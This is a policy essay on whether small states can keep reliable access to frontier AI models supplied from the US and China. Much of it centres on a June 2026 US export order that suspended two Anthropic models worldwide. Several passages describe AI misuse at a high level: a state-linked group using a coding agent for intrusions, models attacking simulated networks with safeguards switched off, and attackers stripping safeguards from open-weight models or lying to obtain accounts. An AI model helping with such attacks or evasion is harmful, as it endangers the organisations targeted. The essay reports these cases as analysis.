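# Whether small states can keep reliable access to frontier AI under concentrated foreign supply

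## What counts as reliable access, and who controls the supply?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies in the United States and China train nearly all of them. The rest of the world mostly buys access to them as an online service, run from data centres that are usually abroad. Reliable access therefore depends on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. Japan and Germany are in this position too, but their large markets and useful industries give them bargaining power that most small states lack.

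The usual population limit for a small state comes from the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations with 108 members. When the group began in 1992, a country needed fewer than 10 million people to join, but some members have since outgrown that limit (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). The simplest working definition of a small state is a country with fewer than 10 million people today.

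Countries under that line have very little in common except size. Singapore has about six million people, a very high income and a government-backed family of language models, SEA-LION, built for Southeast Asian languages. Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people but belongs to the European Union, which gives it a share in European supercomputers and a say in European trade policy. Tonga has about 100,000 people on islands in the South Pacific and a yearly economic output of roughly half a billion US dollars. A one-gigawatt AI data centre would cost about eighty times that output, based on the estimate of close to 40 billion dollars cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

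"Frontier" can be defined by a fixed amount of training computation or by comparison with the best models available at the time. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use a threshold from California law, under which a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By that definition, not even France or Canada hosts a frontier developer, because the models of Mistral and Cohere are estimated to fall below the threshold. But training runs keep growing, so a model that passed the threshold two years ago may be mediocre now. The relative definition is more useful because it reflects what matters to customers, which is how a model compares with the best current ones.

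### Four things a country can have access to

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, divides AI into hardware, software (models and data), and an interface layer where applications combine the two. A customer can buy at any level, and the level largely determines who can later take the purchase away.

Most people use AI through a finished service, such as a chatbot or a translation tool inside office software. A company or ministry that wants to build its own product uses an API (application programming interface) to send requests from its software to a model running on the provider's machines. In both cases, the model stays with the provider.

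Some developers let anyone download their trained models' weights, the very large set of numbers that make up each model. Anyone who has the weights of these "open-weight" models and suitable machines can run them without asking the developer. Running a model to get answers is called inference, and it costs much less than training. It still needs serious hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips working together to run Kimi K3, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. Those chips, and the data centres that house them, are the fourth thing a country may or may not have.

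| Form of access | What the customer holds | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished service | An account | The seller of the application, the provider of the model inside it, the cloud company, and the governments with authority over any of them |
| API | A key and a contract | The provider, any cloud company that resells the model, and their governments |
| Weights | A copy of the model | For the copy in hand, only someone with power over the machines it runs on; for the next version, the developer, the download site and their governments |
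| Chips and data centres | Physical machines | For new machines and parts, chip companies and exporting governments; for machines already running, local power and network operators |

Moving down the table does more to delay the effects of a cutoff than to make a state independent. A provider can close an API in minutes, while a chip embargo leaves installed machines running and takes effect over years as they wear out or become outdated. The customer also takes on more of the cost and engineering at each step, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski find that almost every state outside the two producers uses frontier models through APIs and cloud services.

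### Five tests of reliability

The most basic test of reliable access is whether a ministry, a hospital or a student in the country can get the service today, lawfully and at a price they can pay. A country that a provider leaves off its list of supported places fails this test, however good the provider's engineering is.

Continuity of service is a separate matter. It is about long, rare interruptions, especially those with no announced end, which the usual uptime percentages don't distinguish from short, frequent ones. A service that fails for one hour every week and a service that fails for 52 hours in a row once a year both have about 99.4 percent uptime. Office workers would probably tolerate the weekly hour, but a hospital or tax office that had reorganised its work around the model might find the long outage much harder to cope with.

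Reliable access also depends on how current the service is. The natural measure is the capability lag, the number of months by which the models a country can use trail the best ones. Keeping this lag short can conflict with continuity, as it does in Switzerland, a small state of about nine million people that trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. Apertus performs below the frontier, yet the Canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than from Llama Scout, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) treats the case as a typical tradeoff between capability and domestic control. How much a lag matters depends on the task. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, describes the question of which uses need frontier models as critical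 and often unresolved.

The fourth test is whether the terms stay stable. Price, permitted uses, data rules and the list of eligible users can all change while the service keeps running, and a customer can lose a great deal as a result.

The last test is recourse, meaning what a customer can do when one of the other tests fails. An ordinary service contract may give refunds or credits if the provider's machines break down. It usually gives nothing if the provider's own government orders a withdrawal, because the provider has broken no promise that it had the power to keep. Recourse would then have to come from a promise between governments, a right of appeal, or a substitute already in place.

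No form of access does well on all five. An API offers the newest models but weak protection against withdrawal. Weights on a local machine will run for as long as the machine does, but they become more outdated every month.

### Where the supply sits

The most quoted figures on concentration come from the Sovereign AI Index, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The August 2026 version of the index's main page, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, puts 90 percent of the computing power for developing and deploying frontier AI in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the April edition, report that all fifty top-ranked models came from those two countries. The August version puts the share at "virtually all", based on the LMArena leaderboard of 30 July 2026. LMArena ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers,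 so it measures user preference, which is only a rough guide to capability.

CNAS measured neither figure itself. The 90 percent is an estimate that comes from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, and it is now about a year and a half old. As of May 2025, that source gave the United States about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and China 15 percent. The underlying dataset, Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, lists more than 500 facilities, but Epoch, a research group, estimates that these made up only 10 to 20 percent of existing global performance in March 2025. Epoch still thinks the distribution is broadly representative, though it has since retired the dataset.

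It is probably about right. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses a different Epoch database, with observations up to August 2026, and finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. Epoch assigns machines to the country where they stand, which if anything understates American control, because American companies also operate data centres abroad. Companies rather than governments own most of this capacity. Their share of AI computing rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

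CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts efforts to escape dependence on foreign AI. Its method note limits it to government-backed projects outside the United States and China that began or gained new investment after 1 December 2022. Where a budget is public, the government must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes contracts that only buy access to a commercial model. That makes sense for an index of domestic capability, but it omits the most common way for a small state to use AI.

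By mid-2026 CNAS had found 184 projects in 67 countries, and 40 percent of those countries had just one. Investment is far more concentrated than the projects themselves, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total. Uruguay and Paraguay, both small states, entered CNAS's count for the first time in the latest edition. Papua New Guinea launched the first project in the Pacific, and Tonga has none. CNAS reports that more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia, an American chip designer, supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. In CNAS's reading, a national data centre mostly moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

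### How concentration becomes power

A small state cannot judge its risk from market concentration alone. Two manufacturers build most of the world's commercial airliners, and few governments worry about it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of when a central position becomes a weapon. It starts from network theory, which treats actors as connected nodes. New nodes tend to attach to those that already have many connections, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

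A state with authority over the hub also needs domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, with the internet. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT and also cut countries off from it. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institution for demanding that they exclude another state.

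Frontier AI fits part of this account closely. A foreign ministry's requests pass through the provider's machines, so the provider's government could monitor them if it can compel disclosure. The US government showed that it had the legal means to exclude users in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski describe that order as a chokepoint closing, and add that the hub in this case is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, rather than a network.

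That difference matters more than they allow. A bank that leaves SWIFT alone gains little because the banks it needs to reach are still there, whereas a ministry can change its AI provider without anybody else moving. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. AI models fall somewhere between those commodities and SWIFT, and the power of the producer states seems to rest more on the scarcity of good models than on lock-in. That power should therefore shrink if good substitutes spread, unlike power over SWIFT.

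Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the political scientists whose view Farrell and Newman dispute, expected networks to have several hubs and the imbalances between them to fade. AI does have several hubs if each company counts as one. Having several suppliers helps a small state if one company restricts access, but not if Washington issues an order that covers every American provider.

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that ordinary trade between a large and a small country gives the large one some power over the small one, whatever either side intends, because the large country could give up the trade far more easily. Suppose a country spends $20 million a year with an AI provider whose annual revenue is $50 billion. Ending the relationship would reduce the provider's revenue by 0.04 percent, but the country's offices and firms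 would lose a tool they have built into their work.

Ernest Liu and David Yang turn this idea into a measurement in *International Power*, a 2025 working paper. For each pair of countries, they calculate the difference in how much each depends on imports from the other, sector by sector, and give more weight to sectors with a low trade elasticity, where buyers cannot easily switch. By this measure, China has outsized influence over its trading partners and the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). That ranking covers trade as a whole and is probably reversed for AI services.

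A small state will not become a large customer, but it can make switching easier by keeping a second supplier or a model of its own ready. This reduces the first supplier's power even if the state never switches. The state can also gain leverage by holding something the producer state wants, such as critical minerals, cheap energy or valuable data. Stanford FSI warns that such leverage may work only once, since suppliers will then look for other sources, and finds it unclear what leverage states without such assets could use.

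### Target, bystander, or not worth serving

Theories of coercion assume that one government wants to punish another or push it into a different policy. A small state can be the target. A target can at least find out what the other government wants, and it can concede, resist or look for another supplier.

A small state is a bystander when it loses access through an order aimed at someone else, or at a danger in the model itself. It has no dispute to settle with the government that issued the order. Farrell and Newman open with an example from finance. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States, and European allies protested. Concessions would not have helped those firms much. A bystander needs an exemption, and it needs someone in the government issuing the order to remember it.

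A state can lack access because it is unprofitable to serve, even if no one has made a hostile decision to exclude it. Entering any national market has fixed costs, such as legal review, tax registration, payment arrangements and support in the local language. A company with a 50 percent margin on $2 million of sales in a country earns $1 million there before these costs, so it has a commercial reason to stay away if they exceed that amount. Diplomatic goodwill does not change this calculation, but lower entry costs or a larger joint market could.

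A state can also move from one position to another. A new export rule can require providers to check customers in every foreign market, including countries it wasn't meant to restrict. A provider will pay for these checks to stay in a large market, but in one the size of Tonga's they may cost more than its total revenue there.

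## What would a small state lose if access stopped or fell behind?

If a small state suddenly lost access to a model, the services built on it would break. Those services would keep working if the state only fell behind and had to use an older model, but perhaps less well than the newest models would allow.

*Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article by Roy Ka-Wei Lee, describes a hypothetical loss of access from a customer's side. A traveller asks a bank's AI assistant about a suspicious transaction, and the model behind the assistant becomes unavailable while it is checking the traveller's identity. If the bank's model were only behind the frontier, the traveller would still get an answer, perhaps a slightly worse one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that real firms stopped mid-task in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew models the firms had built into their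 daily work.

The harm from losing access can last much longer than the interruption itself. Suppose a tax office receives 28,000 returns a month and can process 30,000 with an AI model but only 20,000 without it. If access stops for one month, 8,000 returns are left waiting. When access resumes, the office can clear only 2,000 extra returns a month, so it needs four months to catch up. If it had cut staff because the model was doing their work, the backlog would be larger.

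If access stopped, some work may have no manual version to return to. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports a Microsoft survey in which 66 percent of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they could not have created a year earlier, compared with 58 percent globally. These figures may well be too high, because users were judging their own work and Microsoft sells AI tools.

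If access stops, an office can restore its service by switching to an older model on its own machines, but it will then have fallen behind.

### How much small states use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. Five of the ten countries with the highest shares were small states: Singapore, Norway, Ireland, New Zealand and Qatar. The United States came 21st. The table below adds earlier figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and newer ones from an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

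| Share of working-age people using generative AI (%) | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 44.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| Norway | 46.4 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Qatar | 38.3 | 41.8 | 43.5 |
| United States | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33 |
| World | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Use is also growing quickly in some poorer small states. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by about 32 percent in Mongolia and 31 percent in Laos, although neither country is in Microsoft's top 25.

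Anthropic's index compares a country's use of the Claude chat service with its working-age population, and a score of 1 means the two are in proportion. In September 2025 Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6 and Nigeria at 0.2. Singapore still ranked ahead of Australia in the data released in March 2026, according to *Anthropic Data Shows Australia Punches Above Weight in AI Adoption* (Pinkston, 2026). *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia ranked first in the June edition, with a score above six. Income explains much of the variation. In Anthropic's 2025 data, a country with 1 percent more output per person scored about 0.7 percent higher. If that relationship holds over large differences, a country ten times as rich uses Claude about five times as much per person.

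Neither measure shows how much harm a loss of access would do. Microsoft counts someone who tried a chatbot once in the quarter the same as a programmer who uses one all day. Anthropic's index covers only its own chat service, so it misses uses that a loss of access would break, such as a bank assistant that reaches Claude through an API.

The data are also weakest for the smallest countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft estimates AI use from activity on its own platforms, then adjusts for device access and mobile use. The latest edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The United Nations has 193 members, so at least 46 of them are missing. Where Microsoft has too little data to estimate a country's share, it uses the regional average, which does not measure use in that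 country, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

The better evidence on small islands comes from people who have run government technology there, such as Mohamed Shareef, who draws on his time as the minister responsible for technology in the Maldives in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*. The country has 1,190 islands and can't put a government service counter on each, so it must provide services online. A small state buying a digital identity system may find two credible sellers, compared with twenty for a large state. Data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff.

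Shareef writes about government technology in general and gives no figures for frontier model use, but his account suggests that low personal use can hide a serious dependence. Singapore has far more AI-based services to lose than the Maldives, but it also has engineers who can move them to another model. An island government might have only one or two such services and nobody to move them.

### What a lag costs

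A lag can be measured in terms of a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

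If that pace holds, a lag of *g* months divides the time horizon by 2^(*g*/3.6). A three-month lag cuts 27 hours to about 15, a lag of six and a half months cuts it to just under 8, and a year's lag cuts it to less than 3. If the lag stays constant, so does the ratio, but the gap in hours grows. After another year at this pace, the best models would manage tasks of about 270 hours, and models three months behind would manage about 150.

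A country whose models handle tasks half as long does not lose half the benefit of AI. If the lag is steady, the country still gets each new ability, only later. If a new model would save a tax office $1 million a year, a three-month wait costs the office $250,000 once, and after that it saves the full $1 million a year. An office that uses AI to translate letters may gain nothing when the time horizon rises from 8 hours to 27, and a ministry that changes its model every two years will hardly notice a three-month delay.

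Many people don't use the strongest model even when they could. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus, its line of highly capable models, served 10 percent of conversations in its chat and office-work products. In Claude Code, its programming tool, the share was 54 percent. Price and usage limits probably explain part of the difference, so the 10 percent isn't an exact measure of what people need. But the gap suggests that a lag in access would hurt programmers sooner than most other users.

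Losing access or falling behind would also hurt firms that compete with foreign companies. An Estonian software company bidding against a rival with better models can lose the contract, and getting the same models three months later won't win it back. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for small, open economies that sell digital services, losing competitiveness may matter as much as losing security.

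### The argument from cyber-defence

A lag could be especially dangerous in computer security, because defenders have to keep up with attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski start with a case from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group it linked to the Chinese state using Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the group had to check the agent's findings by hand because the agent sometimes made them up.

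Models have improved since then. In July 2026, British and American government testers published results from a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. The strongest closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten with their safeguards switched off. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated attack at about £65.

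An export order would take little away from attackers, who can keep using open-weight models and train the safeguards out of them, or lie to get ordinary commercial accounts. A hospital or power company that obeys the law would lose its service. It may need that service for defence, because a model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who have to fix them. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine, early enough for developers to fix it before attackers who knew of it could exploit it.

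Woodward and Rogoyski then borrow an idea from Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about "trailing-edge" organisations. These organisations face attackers strengthened by AI, but can't use AI defences themselves because they have little money and old computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a whole country is in this position if high prices, poor infrastructure or another government's export decision prevents its defenders from using frontier models.

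The argument is weakest in its claim about what attackers keep. An attacker who relies on an open-weight model has no better model than a cut-off country could run, because the country can download the same one. When Anthropic disabled its two models for everyone in June, attackers with ordinary accounts lost them too. The argument would hold up better if an order excluded customers by nationality, since attackers can lie about where they come from, or if the attacker were a producer state with its own frontier models. In other cases, the small state's main problem is that it lacks the people and machines to run a good model, which is closer to Murphy and Stone's original point than to the argument about export orders.

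Most successful intrusions also still depend on basic weaknesses, as Woodward and Rogoyski accept. Attackers get in through outdated software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. In 2022 Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, declared a national emergency after a ransomware campaign against its government, before any model could have run such an attack. A frontier model will not protect a ministry that never installs updates, and much routine defence, such as sorting through logs and deciding which updates are most urgent, can be done without one.

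Cheap attacks do make those basic weaknesses more dangerous. When an intrusion took a skilled team weeks, a ministry in a small, poor country could hope it wasn't worth attacking, but at £65 an attempt it probably is. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that frontier models may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. That is a strong reason for a small state to speed up its repairs, but a weaker reason to think it needs the best model to do so.

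### Useful models and the best models

Outside security, the case for putting usefulness first is fairly strong. In a Straits Times opinion article, *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan argues that most governments, firms and citizens in the region need affordable, reliable AI more than the top-ranked model. A model that works well in English but badly in Khmer or Lao is of limited use in a local clinic, however cheap it is. Chan also warns that a public agency may discover too late that it cannot afford to switch providers.

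The adoption figures fit this view. The United States has many of the best models, yet the share of working-age people who use AI there is about half of Singapore's. Microsoft concluded from the spread of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a free chatbot and open-weight models, that access and availability shape adoption as much as model quality does. DeepSeek did well where American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. In Belarus, a small state of about nine million people, it had 56 percent of the market in 2025. The share of Belarusians using AI still rose by more than a quarter between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. So people can find another chatbot when American companies are largely absent, but that does little to help a ministry that has built its software around one company's API.

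Usefulness depends more on frontier capability in languages that models have handled badly. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100 on a test based on South Korea's university entrance exam. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after all users got GPT-4o. A Korean user who was four months behind would have had a weaker but usable tool, while one who still had GPT-3.5 would have found it close to useless. Use in South Korea surged as the models improved, although government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoon images also contributed.

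Korean has tens of millions of speakers. Lao, Estonian and Samoan have far fewer, and none is among the 14 languages in the benchmark Microsoft uses to track progress outside English. The first model good enough for everyday work in such a language may be one of the newest, in which case even a short lag in access delays ordinary uses.

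## Can a foreign government switch off a model everywhere? The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 a US government order took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable AI models, offline for about 18 days in every country, including the United States. Anthropic had launched them on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards. If a user asked it about a sensitive subject, such as hacking or dangerous biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

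Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic had started this invitation-only programme in April, with an earlier version of Mythos, to help organisations find and fix weaknesses in their software. By early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fortune (2026) reported that the participating institutions came from about 15 countries, so more than 170 countries had no institution in the programme.

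On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours and left its other models running.

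Anthropic also disputed the reasons for the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It objected that the letter contained no specific details and that it had since received only verbal evidence. It considered the reported weakness narrow and had found that other public models could discover the same software flaws. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, frontier companies would have to stop releasing new models.

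Accounts of the hours before the letter differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, cites press reports that the company had only ninety minutes to respond. It also cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

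On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, to report malicious activity to the US government, and to cooperate on procedures for these models and future ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

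Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer than American ones. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it was still working with the government on access for its international partners. The licence requirement had ended, but these partners did not yet have the model.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the detailed rules, which are in the Export Administration Regulations.

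The government ordinarily publishes a proposed export rule and invites public comment. An "is informed" letter lets BIS skip that process by privately telling one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect at once. BIS had fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, whereas Anthropic's covered every foreign person.

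Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which seems hard to apply to a hospital in Iceland. The briefing finds a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

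Export law also explains why Americans lost the models. It controls what foreigners receive, even inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a Danish engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to Denmark. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality and had no reliable way to check it.

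A provider may not know who is using its model through an API. An American firm's software can pass on requests from foreign staff or customers, and it may switch to the newest model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in its guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that such indirect use could also count as an export.

Christakis doubts that the US government had a better tool for stopping everyone from using the models. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to forbidding a product, and no agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. So the government had no clear legal power to stop Americans from using the models, but Americans lost access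 because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users.

Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality controls. If providers build them, the next suspension could cut off everyone except Americans. That would be worse for small states, because in June a very large group of American customers wanted the model back too, and next time they might have no reason to complain.

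### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department had never before enforced export controls against the use of a running model. Transferring a copy of the weights is fairly similar to an ordinary export because the recipient then has the technology, whereas a ministry that uses an API receives only the model's answers.

Past practice weakens the government's case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have had little purpose if BIS already had that power.

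Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". Giving a foreigner access inside the United States is an export only if the company releases technology to that person. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of getting at technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights or design.

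The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk. Experts can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code that programmers write from object code, the translated version that a computer runs. Export rules still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

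A more promising argument is that export law covers some of a model's answers. The law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers such as help with a cyberattack. But that would justify blocking those answers. A ban on the whole model would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was in dispute. Lutnick also put the models themselves under control without identifying the items they supposedly help people develop or use.

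The critics seem to have the better legal case, but it did not get the models back any sooner. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Congress must clearly authorise such a far-reaching power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that the Supreme Court relied on the same principle in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, while the case was still pending.

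The legal doubts matter less to a small state than to a court. Anthropic obeyed an order it thought mistaken, and other providers would probably do the same. Even if a judge later annulled such an order, customers abroad could by then have gone weeks or months without the service.

### Who was on the trusted-partner list

Lutnick attached the list of trusted partners to his letter of 26 June as "Annex A". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says it named more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. A source quoted in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (Dey and Shepardson, 2026) said many were Fortune 500 companies. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The names were not made public, and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's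 Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) said it was unclear which companies the government would select.

The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. An Estonian working for a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but Estonia's cyber-defence agency could not have got access even if it had been a Glasswing member. Nationality had been the reason for the shutdown, but access now depended on working for an approved American organisation.

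Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so approval was not secure either. Semafor reported that US officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly with a South Korean telecoms company in mind. A small state that buys network equipment from China might face the same objection even if it has good relations with Washington.

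### What small states experienced

Small states outside Project Glasswing heard of the suspension when everybody else did. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes African governments, many of them in small states, reading about it in the news on Monday morning, three days after the order. They had received no warning, and nobody could tell them when the models would come back.

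The US government had published no criteria, so foreign ministries could not work out what made a model dangerous enough to suspend or what would be enough to restore it. Semafor reported that foreign governments still lacked information after the partial clearance. They also had nowhere to appeal. A ministry could complain to Anthropic, but the company could not lawfully restore access.

The decision rested with officials in Washington. Wingrove and Metz report that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their concerns. Anthropic could offer changes to its safeguards and promises about future models. Small states took no part in these talks and would have had little to offer.

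The practical damage was probably small for most of them. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few institutions had built their work around it. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that is the number who could use it, not the number who relied on it. Most customers kept their service by falling back to Opus 4.8, a slightly older model that was still running.

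Some users had more trouble. Software that called Fable 5 directly stopped working until someone changed it. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. But the model had been on the market for only two weeks when the company sued. Foreign organisations that used Mythos to defend their networks were also less well served by a weaker model.

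The outcome might have been much worse if the order had come later or covered more models. A year after the launch, ministries and hospitals might have rebuilt their work around Fable 5. Lutnick could also have named Opus 4.8, which would have made it useless to fall back on another model from the same company. The June suspension shows fairly well how quickly a government can withdraw a model, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the next withdrawal would do.

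### Off switch, clumsy safety measure or aberration?

Woodward and Rogoyski take the June suspension as proof that a government can withdraw a commercial model at any time by administrative order. They are clearly right on that narrow point, since a single letter was enough even though the company disagreed with it. They also expect the precedent to outlast this administration, and note that China could restrict its companies' future models too. President Emmanuel Macron of France drew a similar lesson, warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

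Christakis disagrees with some European politicians who called the order a "kill switch", a term that implies it was aimed at Europe. According to the press reports he relies on, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they turned to export law, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. Taking the models away from American companies as well would have made little sense if Washington had wanted to deprive Europe of a useful technology.

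He does not defend the order. Nationality is a poor guide to danger, since the order covered a French or British cyber-defender but not an American criminal. But he thinks European governments would also have come under pressure to act if they had received a credible warning about a model's safeguards.

This account is persuasive for 12 June but fits 26 June less well. By then the government was choosing which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5, and every one it chose was American. The choice need not have been hostile, since officials may have started with the organisations they knew and had a duty to protect. A small state would still have been left out, because nobody drawing up the list had a duty to consider it.

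The suspension may also have been an aberration, the result of a feud between one company and one administration. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable abilities. If the feud was the main cause, a country that buys from another provider faces a lower risk of a similar suspension.

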